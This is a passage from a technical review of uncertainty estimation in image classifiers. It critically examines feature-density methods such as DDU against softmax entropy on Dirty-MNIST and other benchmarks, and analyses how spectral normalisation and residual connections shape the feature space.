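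This is why the log ratio in the four-point example was linear. They infer from this link that the features of a trained softmax classifier might be roughly Gaussian within each class. The inference is weak, because many distributions other than Gaussians would also lead to a softmax. But they also offer evidence that assigning each test image to the nearest class by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using the softmax layer.

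For a 34-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers from SVHN as the OOD images, the plain score had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the highest softmax probability. Changing each input pixel slightly in the direction that increases the score raised the AUROC to 0.983. Combining scores from several layers instead raised it to 0.984, and doing both raised it to 0.991. The pixel changes require a backward pass for every input, and combining layers requires weights, which Lee and colleagues learned from validation examples. Mukhoti and colleagues object that the competitive results depended on these additions and on held-out OOD data, but Lee and colleagues report that they could also tune the method without OOD data and keep its performance.

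DDU drops both additions and gives each class its own covariance, which Mukhoti and colleagues found better for OOD detection than a shared one. This makes the class probabilities from Bayes' rule less trustworthy far from the data. If the second class in the four-point example had a standard deviation of 2 in each direction, the Gaussians would give the first class a probability of 0.97 at (0, 0). At (0, 8), directly above the first class's mean, they would give the second class a probability of almost 1, because its wider Gaussian falls off more slowly. DDU never uses these probabilities, so their unreliability doesn't affect it.

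Lee and colleagues wanted to detect abnormal inputs and didn't try to measure ambiguity. Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, took both uncertainties from one density model. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the activations for each class the network predicted. They used the negative log density, $-\log q(z)$, as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the class probabilities from Bayes' rule as aleatoric uncertainty. To test the aleatoric measure, they removed the most uncertain test inputs step by step and checked whether accuracy rose on the rest. In the deeper layers, this entropy behaved much like softmax entropy and deep ensembles.

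That result is compatible with the Gaussian model's poor calibration on CIFAR-10, because removing inputs in order of uncertainty tests only their ranking, which can be right even when the probabilities are badly overconfident. Objective mismatch is therefore a stronger argument against using the entropy to measure how ambiguous an input is than against using it to rank inputs.

Their OOD detection was weaker. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the density at the deepest layer reached an AUROC of only 0.736. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest feature collapse and objective mismatch as reasons. Two details make the comparison with DDU less direct. The deepest layer had only ten dimensions, one for each class, so it was apparently the logit layer, which has already lost much of the information in the features. A ten-member ensemble also reached only 0.723 in the same experiment,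 whereas Mukhoti and colleagues' five-member ensemble, scored by mutual information, reached 0.972 on the same datasets. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from how the networks were trained rather than from the density model.

### Later variants

In *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?*, Sun, van Breugel and colleagues (2022) replaced the Gaussians with a kernel density, an average of small bumps centred on the features of known examples. They use it to explain why another uncertainty method flagged an input. They call an input OOD if its density is lower than that of every training example. They call it a boundary case if it lies near validation examples that the network correctly assigned to a class other than the one predicted for the input. They also mark inputs that lie near validation examples the network wrongly assigned to the predicted class, since another mistake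 is likely there. An input can belong to both of the last two groups.

The boundary score is a density, so unlike entropy it is low for unfamiliar inputs. In the four-point example, the boundary score of an input predicted to be in the first class is the density of the second class at that input. This is 0.0215 at (2, 0), 0.00005 at (0, 0), and nearly zero at (2, 8), where softmax entropy is at its maximum.

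Sun and colleagues tested the categories on Dirty-MNIST using a small three-layer convolutional network, with pictures of clothing as the OOD inputs. They scored each category by F1, which combines the share of flagged inputs that belong to the category with the share of the category that was flagged, and has a maximum of 1. The scores were 1.000 for clothing, 0.961 for boundary cases and 0.924 for likely mistakes. DDU has no counterpart to the likely-mistake category. If the network consistently misread a clear digit, DDU would classify that digit as familiar and unambiguous.

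A different line of work feeds the density back into the prediction. In evidential deep learning, a network outputs a positive number $\alpha_c$ for each class instead of a probability. These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The expected probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c$ divided by the sum $\alpha_0$, and a larger $\alpha_0$ means that the distribution is more concentrated. Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, compute the GDA log density of an input and rescale it to a number $s$ between 0 and 1, where 0 is the lowest value in the training set and 1 the highest. They then set

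$$\alpha_c = \exp(s\,\ell_c).$$

The expected class probabilities are a softmax with temperature $1/s$. At full density ($s = 1$) they are the ordinary softmax outputs, and at $s = 0$ every class is equally likely. An input with a logit difference of 8 gets a top probability of 0.9997 at $s = 1$, 0.982 at $s = 0.5$ and 0.5 at $s = 0$. A shoe whose features have low density therefore no longer gets a confident prediction, which warns anyone who sees only the class probabilities.

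But with the logits used above, $4-2z_1$ and $2z_1-4$, the ambiguous point (2, 0) and the unfamiliar point (0, 8) both have $\alpha = (1, 1)$, so no score computed from $\alpha$ can separate them. Larger logits for both classes at the ambiguous point would raise its $\alpha_0$ and restore the difference, but Yoon and Kim's results show little sign of this. They detected OOD images using the highest expected probability as the aleatoric score and $\alpha_0$ as the epistemic one. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD data, the area under the precision-recall curve, another measure of detection, was 85.50% for the aleatoric score and 85.54% for the epistemic score, compared with 78.87% and 79.12% for standard evidential learning. Adding density improved detection, but the two scores detected OOD images about equally well, and the test had no deliberately ambiguous images that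 might have shown a difference between them.

### Too few examples per class

The density formula contains $\Sigma_c^{-1}$, which exists only if the features of class $c$ vary in every direction. A covariance computed from $n$ points can capture variation in at most $n-1$ directions. The CIFAR-100 dataset has 500 training images per class, and Wide-ResNet-28-10 has 640 features, so every class covariance has no inverse.

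*Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) recommends sharing one covariance among the classes, which helps because all 50,000 images then contribute to it. But *Igeood* (2022) notes that even the shared covariance in the Mahalanobis method often lacks full rank, because some features are constant or combinations of others. The usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variation. Another option is to reduce the number of features first. In the 2019 paper, a reduction of up to 90% kept 99.5% of the information in the features, and Postels and colleagues also reduced the dimension before fitting their mixtures.

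DDU keeps separate covariances, so it needs a different repair. A simple option is to add a small number $\varepsilon$ to each diagonal entry, which raises the variance in every direction by $\varepsilon$. *High-Dimensional Regularized Discriminant Analysis* (2016) describes this as shrinking the covariance towards the identity matrix. *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition* (2026) calls it suboptimal because a singular covariance contains information about the data's structure that a classifier could use.

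The choice of repair can determine whether an unfamiliar input is detected. Suppose that in the four-point example the second feature were zero for every training input. A pseudo-inverse would ignore that feature and give (0, 8) the same score as (0, 0), even though a second feature of 8 is what makes the input unusual. Adding $\varepsilon = 0.01$ gives (0, 8) a squared distance of 6,400, which flags it. But with $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a harmless deviation of 0.1 has a squared distance of 100, enough to push a normal input well below the threshold.

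Extreme values of this kind appear in Mukhoti and colleagues' results. They trained a ResNet-18, which has 512 features, on parts of Dirty-MNIST. The average log density of the test set was about −270 trillion with 1% of the training data, −79 trillion with 2%, and −1,279 with 10%. They present the rise as epistemic uncertainty falling with more data. But these subsets contain roughly 120, 240 and 1,200 images per class, and the covariances are singular in the first two because each class has fewer images than features. Most of the jump between 2% and 10% probably reflects the covariances ceasing to be singular. 10% of CIFAR-10 also has fewer images per class (500) than features, yet the average there was only −1,715, so the shortage of images isn't the whole explanation. The amount added to the covariance diagonal presumably matters as well.

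A class can also have enough training images to make its covariance matrix invertible but too few to set a reliable threshold. GDA fits its means and covariances to the training inputs, so those inputs look more typical than new ones from the same source. If 512 features are exactly Gaussian and a class has 1,000 training images, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 511 for the training images and 1,053 for new images of the same class. A threshold taken from the training data would reject nearly all the new images. With 5,000 images per class, as in CIFAR-10, it would still reject about a third of them instead of the intended 1%. Setting the threshold on held-out data avoids this problem. Published AUROCs don't show the problem because AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold.

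## Do the two signals separate when ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs are tested together?

Mukhoti and colleagues tested clear, ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs in one experiment. They made a set of ambiguous digits, Ambiguous-MNIST, and mixed it in equal parts with the ordinary MNIST digits to form Dirty-MNIST. For unfamiliar inputs, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing and shoes.

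### Making ambiguous digits

Mukhoti and colleagues made the images with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent representation, and can decode such a list back into an image. They blended the latent representations of two MNIST digits and decoded the result. Blending a 4 and a 9, for example, can produce a smudge that could be either digit.

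They then trained an ensemble on MNIST and used its softmax probabilities to sample labels for each image. The members were LeNets, small convolutional networks, according to Mukhoti and colleagues' notebook for building the dataset. They also used the ensemble to remove "junk" images, those with high mutual information. Finally, they stratified each class's images by softmax entropy to keep a wide range from mildly to highly ambiguous.

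Two decoded images can have the same average prediction of (0.5, 0.5) even if the ensemble members agree on one and disagree on the other. The filter keeps the image they agree on and would probably remove the other. This is reasonable because the ensemble's probabilities make poor labels for a blob that resembles no digit. But the filter also removes images that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, which are the hardest to assign to one kind of uncertainty. The remaining images are ambiguous but familiar to an ensemble of neural networks, which makes a clean split between the two signals more likely.

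Mukhoti and colleagues explain on the dataset's download page, *ddu dirty mnist*, that the 60,000 ambiguous training examples are 6,000 different images with ten labels each. Having ten labels per image also reduces the harm from memorising them. If an evenly ambiguous image is labelled 4 six times and 9 four times, a network that memorises all ten labels will output probabilities of 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9. The entropy of that output is 0.673 nats, close to the correct 0.693.

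People often disagree with these labels. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, about six annotators per image relabelled 2,484 of the ambiguous digits, and the most common label changed for about a third of them. The sample deliberately included many difficult images, so the rate for the whole dataset may be lower, and some of the changes must be on images where the top two labels were nearly tied. Near-ties can't explain all the disagreement, because on test images where the annotators were unanimous, a LeNet trained on the synthetic labels matched their label only 78% of the time, compared with 93% for one trained on the annotators' majority labels.

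Dirty-MNIST is still a valid test, because aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy of the process that produces the labels, and here that process is random by construction. But it tests ambiguity for a network, which may differ from ambiguity for people. The same relabelling project found 1,392 exact duplicates among the 12,000 ambiguous images, and some images appear in both the training and test sets. Those test images are as familiar as training images, which again slightly favours a clean separation between the two signals.

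### Digits against clothing

Mukhoti and colleagues trained LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation (the network required for DDU) on Dirty-MNIST. They then measured how well each signal separates clothing from the test digits, with clear and ambiguous digits pooled.

| Network | Calibration error (percentage points) | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
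| LeNet | 2.22 | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 2.11 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 2.34 | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Softmax entropy does about equally well in all three networks. Feature density ranges from worse than entropy in LeNet to almost perfect in the ResNet. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this gap to the lack of residual connections and spectral normalisation in LeNet and VGG-16, but the networks also differ in depth and other ways that this comparison doesn't control for.

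These figures combine two tasks, telling clothing from clear digits and telling it from ambiguous ones. The test set has equal numbers of clear and ambiguous digits, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 A_{\text{clear}} + \tfrac12 A_{\text{ambiguous}},$$

where each $A$ is the AUROC against one group of digits. Since $A_{\text{clear}}$ can't exceed 1, $A_{\text{ambiguous}}$ is at least twice the combined figure minus 1. For feature density in the ResNet, this gives at least 0.998. Even if every mistake involved an ambiguous digit, density would still rank clothing as less familiar than an ambiguous digit in 99.8% of pairs. This is the strongest result in favour of the split, because it is the comparison on which softmax entropy is supposed to fail.

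For softmax entropy in the ResNet, the same calculation gives at least 0.66, meaning that clothing has higher entropy than an ambiguous digit in at least about two thirds of pairs. The entropies overlap too much for entropy to detect clothing well, but entropy still carries some information about unfamiliarity, as it did in the tests by Pearce and colleagues. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore overstate the failure when they call the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar inputs indistinguishable.

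Clear and ambiguous digits overlap in density, so DDU needs entropy to tell them apart. Mukhoti and colleagues' histograms show higher entropy for ambiguous digits than for clear ones, but the only number they give for the quality of the aleatoric estimate is the calibration error, which is weak evidence, as the opening section explained.

Images of clothing are also easy to detect as unfamiliar, because a coat fills much of the picture with grey, whereas a digit is a few bright strokes on black. Letters, or digits from another script, would be a harder test.

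### Other methods on the same test

Several methods do not do well on Dirty-MNIST, which makes density's score more meaningful. In *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025) call Dirty-MNIST the primary community standard for evaluating both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks. These networks learn a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Drawing several sets of weights gives an ensemble, whose predictive entropy can be split in the usual way. Their network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons, and they drew 100 sets of weights for each test image.

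At full precision, its aleatoric score separated ambiguous from clear digits with an AUROC of 0.970. The DDU experiment lacks a figure of this kind, although this one comes from a different sort of network. Its epistemic score separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of only 0.847, about the same as the softmax entropy of a single LeNet. A larger Bayesian network might do better.

The separation also depended on the activation function and the number of bits used to store each weight, which have little to do with the theory. Borras and colleagues used fewer bits to save memory. When a 7-bit version used the common ReLU activation function, the scores of clothing and ambiguous digits became strongly mixed, but they stayed apart when it used SoftPlus, a smoother one. The separation mostly survived with 4 bits and broke down with 3, even though accuracy barely fell. They judged this partly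 by eye, from scatter plots of the two scores, and AUROC doesn't always match the plots. In one 3-bit version, the AUROC for clothing rose to 0.931, well above the full-precision figure, although they describe the separation as worse.

*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) reports that ordinary deep ensembles also had trouble separating ambiguous digits from clothing, because they gave both high aleatoric uncertainty. This happens when all the members spread their probability for a clothing image over the same few digits, as they would for an ambiguous digit. In that work, training the members to differ raised the epistemic uncertainty of clothing and improved the separation. Feature density doesn't depend on disagreement between members, which may be why a single ResNet did so well.

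*Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses Dirty-MNIST as an example of noisy training data rather than as a test of separation. The paper checks whether a method still detects images of clothing as unfamiliar when many of the familiar images are ambiguous.

### More training data

If density measures epistemic uncertainty and entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty, more training data should raise the density of test images and leave their entropy unchanged. Mukhoti and colleagues trained spectrally normalised ResNet-18s on increasing shares of Dirty-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and trained five-member ensembles on the same data for comparison. The table gives averages over each test set.

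| Training data | Softmax entropy (nats) | Log feature density | Ensemble mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.741 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.658 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.830 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.319 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 0.231 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 0.275 | −325 | 0.048 |

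Density rises and mutual information falls at every step on both datasets, as expected. Entropy falls and then rises on both. Mukhoti and colleagues describe it as staying roughly the same, but it varies more than that suggests. The test images don't change, so their true ambiguity doesn't either, and the difference between average entropies of 0.658 and 0.830 nats must come from the networks. Whatever the true value is, one of those averages must be off by at least 0.086 nats.

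They also report a correlation between negative log density and mutual information of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10. Recomputing these values shows that they are correlations between the three averages in the table, not between the scores of individual images. With only three points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation at least as strong as 0.81, positive or negative, about 40% of the time, and at least as strong as 0.96 about 19% of the time, assuming normally distributed values. Entropy and mutual information are correlated almost as strongly on Dirty-MNIST (−0.80), but this does not show that entropy measures familiarity. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence than the size of the correlations.

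Even the direction is hard to interpret for density. The two enormous values on Dirty-MNIST probably reflect nearly singular covariances, as described in the previous section. There is also a problem of units, because each row of the table comes from a different network with its own feature space. If all 512 features of one network are 2.3 times as large as those of another, its log density is lower by

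$$512 \times \ln 2.3 \approx 426 \text{ nats}$$

even if every input is equally familiar to both. The gap between 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10 is 425 nats. I would therefore put little weight on the absolute densities in this experiment, and more on comparisons between inputs within a single network, such as the one with clothing.

### Choosing images to label

Active learning is a practical test of whether the two signals separate, because labelling ambiguous images does little to improve the model. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled MNIST digits and a pool of unlabelled images. At each step they labelled the five images with the highest uncertainty score, added them to the training set and retrained the model, until they had 300 labels.

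With only clean digits in the pool, the choice of score made a moderate difference. Selecting digits by a single network's softmax entropy took 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, while selecting them by low feature density, as DDU does, took 160. With a three-member ensemble, selecting by predictive entropy took 185 labels and selecting by mutual information took 155. Density therefore did about as well as mutual information with a third of the training compute.

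The next experiment used a pool of 1,000 clean digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Choosing images by density reached 70% accuracy at 240 labels, while choosing by softmax entropy never got above about 50%. The ensemble did well with mutual information. With predictive entropy it did worse than DDU, and this gap grew as the training set grew. This is expected because softmax entropy and predictive entropy are both high for ambiguous digits, so choosing by either one keeps adding images whose labels are close to random.

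Three other single-network scores also did much worse than DDU. One was feature density in a VGG-16, which suggests that density isn't enough without suitable features. The others were SNGP, which replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, and DUQ, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class centre. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that the features of an ambiguous digit can lie between two class centres and far from both, so DUQ scores it much like an unfamiliar input.

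The experiment is good evidence that selecting by density avoids ambiguous images better than selecting by entropy does, but some of this advantage may come from avoiding duplicates. If the pool was the released training set, it contained each ambiguous image ten times. Labelling one copy makes the others familiar, so density-based selection tends to avoid them, whereas their entropy can stay high.

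The other complication is that the training set is small. With 20 to 300 labels, each class has on average 2 to 30 images, so every class covariance is singular throughout the experiment, and the density depends heavily on how the covariances are made invertible. If this is done by adding a small constant to the diagonal, the density mostly reflects how far an image's features lie outside the few directions in which the labelled images vary. The result then supports using distance in feature space to choose which images to label, but provides little evidence about whether the Gaussians describe the features well.

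*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) makes a general objection to active learning as a test of separation. Aleatoric and epistemic scores tend to be correlated, so selecting by one often picks the same inputs as selecting by the other, and similar results don't show that the scores measure the same thing. The objection is weaker here because the mutual-information filter and the large number of ambiguous images were designed to break the correlation. However, this design also makes the pool unlike most real ones. In the benchmark of Hofman and colleagues, which used ordinary datasets, total uncertainty was at least as good a guide as epistemic uncertainty, whereas a pool that is 98% ambiguous is close to the worst case for total uncertainty.

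Density also performed worse with the ambiguous images. It reached 90% accuracy with 160 labels from the clean pool, but only 70% with 240 labels from the ambiguous pool.

### Medical images and faces

This test requires several labels per image, a set of unfamiliar images and a score from feature density, which are rarely all available for natural images. Medical imaging provides some of these. In *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods, including DDU, to fetal ultrasound. They trained ResNet-50s on the same images for four different tasks, such as naming the body part shown or identifying the scanner.

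For nearly every method, networks trained to identify the scanner were best at detecting images from other hospitals and cheaper machines. Networks trained to recognise anatomy were by far the best at detecting unfamiliar views from the original source. So even with the same training images, which inputs count as unfamiliar depends on what the features were trained to distinguish. However, the images had no labels for ambiguity, and the distinction between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs is less clear than with digits and clothing. Wong and colleagues note that blur and low resolution could count as aleatoric, since they remove information needed to determine the label.

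Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on the QUBIQ challenge, a collection of seven medical segmentation tasks in which several experts outline the same structure in each image. The goal was to predict how much the experts disagreed at each pixel. DDU had a Dice score (a measure of overlap, with a maximum of 100) of 82.6, compared with 82.3 for a three-member ensemble and 78.4 for a softmax baseline. They present this as a success for DDU but don't specify which of its two scores they used. If they used feature density, it predicted expert disagreement better than softmax entropy did. That would be useful, but it would also be evidence against the split between the two scores, because entropy is supposed to measure disagreement about familiar images.

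Photographs of faces come closer to a natural version of Dirty-MNIST. In *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) used annotators' votes on the FER+ faces to measure ambiguity, and made unfamiliar inputs by adding noise, blur and other corruptions. They split the predictive entropy of five fine-tuned vision transformers into aleatoric and epistemic scores, and did not use feature density. The aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human disagreement, but the epistemic score also had one of 0.59. At the highest severity of corruption, the epistemic score separated corrupted from clean faces with an average AUROC of only 0.70.

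The split still had some practical value. Inoshita and Ueno rejected inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, kept the rest, and reported their ambiguity. When both methods rejected the same share of corrupted images, this one kept about 1.8 times as many ambiguous faces as a threshold on a single score.

Some of the overlap may be real. An odd expression can be both hard to name and rare in the training set, so both scores should be high. Blurring a face makes it unfamiliar but also hides the details people use to read the emotion, so the votes on the original photograph no longer describe the ambiguity of the blurred version. Dirty-MNIST avoids both situations because its filter removed digits that were both ambiguous and unfamiliar, and its unfamiliar images, such as shoes, don't need to be rated for ambiguity as digits.

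## What do spectral normalisation and residual connections do to the feature space?

On Dirty-MNIST, feature density separated clothing from digits almost perfectly in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but did worse than softmax entropy in a LeNet. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the difference to feature collapse. If LeNet gives many clothing images the same features as digits, no density model fitted afterwards can tell those images from digits.

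Feature collapse happens because classifiers are trained only to predict labels. A digit classifier has to recognise a 7 whatever its position, thickness or slant, so it does better on new digits if its features ignore these. It also gains nothing from recording whether a picture contains laces, because no training label depends on them. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that classifiers can learn to discard a large part of their input information. In the earlier four-point example, the second feature had no effect on the class probabilities, so a feature extractor could drop it without raising the loss. The unfamiliar point (0, 8) would then have the same features as the class mean (0, 0).

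Pearce and colleagues relied on the same filtering to argue that unfamiliar images tend to have weak features and therefore high entropy. Filtering makes a shoe easier to detect as unfamiliar if its remaining features are weak or unusual, but harder if they resemble those of a digit.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* shows a harmful case of feature collapse using two classes of points in the plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, placing a point far from both classes on top of one of them. A network with residual connections and spectral normalisation kept that point away from the training data in feature space.

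The paper also shows that some training objectives directly encourage feature collapse. Deep kernel learning jointly trains a feature extractor and a Gaussian process, which uses the extracted features to predict from an input's similarity to training examples. The objective includes a penalty that grows with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training inputs. Ignoring noise, this determinant is $1-k^2$ for two inputs with similarity $k$, so the network can lower the penalty by giving them nearly identical features.

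### Keeping distances within bounds

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, proposed a constraint on the feature extractor $h$ as part of their method, SNGP. It should be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that for some fixed positive $L_1$ and $L_2$ and all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

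The lower bound provides sensitivity, so two different inputs can't collapse to exactly the same features. The upper bound provides smoothness, so a small change to an image can't move its features far. Density needs both. Without smoothness, a new 7 that differs slightly from a training 7 could have features far from those of any digit, and its density would be as low as that of a shoe image.

How much protection this gives depends on the ratio of the two constants. Suppose a shoe is at least a distance $D$ from every training digit, and a new digit is within $d$ of one of them. The shoe's features are then at least $L_1 D$ from those of any training digit, and the new digit's are within $L_2 d$ of one. The shoe is certain to be farther away in feature space only if

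$$\frac{L_2}{L_1} < \frac{D}{d}.$$

Even then its density could be high, because Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) measures distance to class means rather than to individual training images. If the features of a class formed a ring, GDA would assign the highest density to the empty centre.

### How spectral normalisation works

Before its nonlinearity, a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant. A difference $v$ between two inputs therefore becomes $Wv$. The largest singular value of $W$ is the greatest factor by which this can lengthen any $v$. The matrix

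$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

triples horizontal differences and halves vertical ones, so its largest singular value is 3.

Computing this value exactly at every training step would be slow, so spectral normalisation estimates it by power iteration. One starts with a random unit vector $v$ and repeats

$$u \leftarrow \frac{Wv}{\lVert Wv \rVert}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\lVert W^\top u \rVert}.$$

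Each round turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and $\hat\sigma = u^\top W v$ approaches the largest singular value of $W$. In the example, one round starting from a diagonal vector gives 2.96. Weights change little between training steps, so one round per step, starting from the previous step's vector, keeps the estimate roughly up to date. Mukhoti and colleagues use one round.

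If the estimate $\hat\sigma$ exceeds a chosen coefficient $c$, spectral normalisation replaces $W$ with $cW/\hat\sigma$; otherwise it leaves $W$ unchanged. With $c = 1$, the example matrix's largest stretch factor would fall from 3 to 1, and its vertical factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.17. Spectral normalisation limits stretching but does not prevent shrinking. For example, a layer whose weights are all zero satisfies the limit and maps every input to the same point. The residual connections therefore have to provide the lower bound.

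### The bound for a residual block

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few layers, called the branch, so it computes $f(x) = x + g(x)$. Suppose the branch $g$ has Lipschitz constant $a < 1$, meaning that it never makes the distance between two inputs more than $a$ times as large. The difference between two outputs is

$$f(x) - f(x') = (x - x') + \bigl(g(x) - g(x')\bigr).$$

The second term is at most $a$ times as long as the first. It can lengthen the first term by that much if the two point the same way, or shorten it by that much if they point in opposite directions. By the triangle inequality,

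$$(1-a)\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \le (1+a)\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The shortcut therefore carries the difference through the block, and the branch is too weak to cancel it. Limiting the singular values of the branch's weights keeps $a$ small, since the usual ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, never increases distances. (An appendix by Smith and colleagues, whose work comes up below, gives the lower factor as $1/(1+a)$. This is a slip, because $g(x) = -0.5x$ halves every distance, while $1/1.5$ is 0.67.)

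For several blocks the factors multiply. ResNet-18 has eight, and with $a = 0.5$ in each the bounds are

$$0.5^8 \approx 0.004 \quad\text{and}\quad 1.5^8 \approx 25.6.$$

Their ratio is 6,561, which makes the guarantee very weak. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two MNIST-sized images can't be more than 28 apart. The guarantee would then separate a shoe from a new digit only if the new digit were within about 0.004 of a training image, roughly a change of one grey level in one pixel. With $a = 0.1$ the ratio is only 5, but each block could do little more than copy its input. These are worst cases, and a trained network may distort distances much less, but the bounds alone can't explain why density works so well on Dirty-MNIST.

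### Where real networks leave the theorem

The networks that researchers use don't meet the theorem's conditions. Mukhoti and colleagues chose $c = 3$ for Dirty-MNIST by cross-validation. With a constant of 1 or more, a branch could learn $g(x) = -x$, and the block would then output zero for every input. ResNet-18 also has two convolutions in each branch, so a limit of 3 on each allows the branch to stretch distances by up to nine times. The lower bound therefore no longer follows, though a looser upper bound still holds.

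Researchers choose such large coefficients because small ones reduce accuracy. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* also uses 3, the lowest value that didn't significantly affect accuracy. A layer may still exceed the chosen limit, since the usual estimate of its spectral norm can be too low for convolutions with kernels larger than 1×1.

Batch normalisation is another problem. It standardises each channel of the features and then multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma_i$. If $s_i$ is the channel's standard deviation, the Lipschitz constant of the layer is

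$$\max_i \frac{|\gamma_i|}{s_i}.$$

A channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a scale of 1 has its differences multiplied by 10. In Wide-ResNets trained without spectral normalisation, the same paper found layer constants of up to about 12, and 95% of the channel values were above 1. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, so a convolution limited to 0.9 and followed by batch normalisation with a constant of 12 could stretch distances by a factor of 10.8. The paper proposes dividing the learned scales by a suitable multiple of the layer's constant whenever that constant is too large. This limits how much the whole network can stretch distances, but it restores the lower bound only if each branch's total constant falls below 1.

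Residual networks also reduce the resolution of their feature maps several times. At those points, a standard ResNet replaces the shortcut's plain copy with a one-pixel convolution with a stride of 2. This convolution uses only the top-left pixel of every two-by-two patch, so the shortcut omits three quarters of the pixels.

Mukhoti and colleagues replace this convolution with average pooling, so that every pixel contributes. They also use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so differences between negative values shrink a hundredfold but don't vanish. Both changes reduce the loss of information but don't eliminate it. For example, a patch with one white pixel has the same average wherever that pixel is.

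No such repair could make the whole feature extractor bi-Lipschitz, because its output has fewer dimensions than its input. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that a bi-Lipschitz map is continuous and never sends two different inputs to the same output, and that no such map exists from a space to one with fewer dimensions. Wide-ResNet-28-10 maps the 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features, and the ResNet-18 for Dirty-MNIST maps 784 pixels to 512 features.

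Their argument also gives a way to find collapsed pairs. Near any image, a smooth feature extractor is approximately linear, and a linear map from 3,072 numbers to 640 has at least 2,432 independent directions along which its output doesn't change. A step of length $\varepsilon$ in one of these directions changes the features by only about $\varepsilon^2$. After $n$ such steps that don't cancel out, the image has moved about $n\varepsilon$ and the features at most about $n\varepsilon^2$. Covering the same distance in more, smaller steps therefore makes the change in features arbitrarily small.

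The 2020 proposition on SNGP did not mention dimensions. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) added the condition that input and features have equal dimension, and called strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" in practice.

However, the impossibility result covers every possible input of 3,072 numbers, and most of those look like static. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space, and a network could keep them all distinct and collapse only images that no camera would produce. Whether trained networks do this is an empirical question.

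### Do coarse differences survive?

Smith and colleagues offer an explanation based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies describe slow changes in brightness, such as the outline of a coat, and high frequencies describe fine detail. A convolution with a stride of 2 is the same as a convolution with a stride of 1 followed by dropping every second row and column. Dropping these pixels turns a checkerboard that alternates black and white at every pixel into a uniform picture, but preserves a gradual shading from left to right. By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, dropping pixels loses no information if the image contains no frequencies above half the new sampling rate.

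The low-frequency difference between two images must also survive the residual blocks. Convolutions strengthen or weaken each frequency separately, and batch normalisation rescales whole channels. ReLU is harder to analyse because it mixes frequencies. Smith and colleagues show that it can't increase the low-frequency part of a difference if low frequencies dominate that difference, meaning that their band has more weight than any other band of the same width. A branch with Lipschitz constant $a < 1$ then also shrinks the low-frequency difference. Writing $H$ for a filter that keeps only low frequencies, the earlier argument gives

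$$\lVert H f(x) - H f(x') \rVert \ge (1-a)\lVert H x - H x' \rVert.$$

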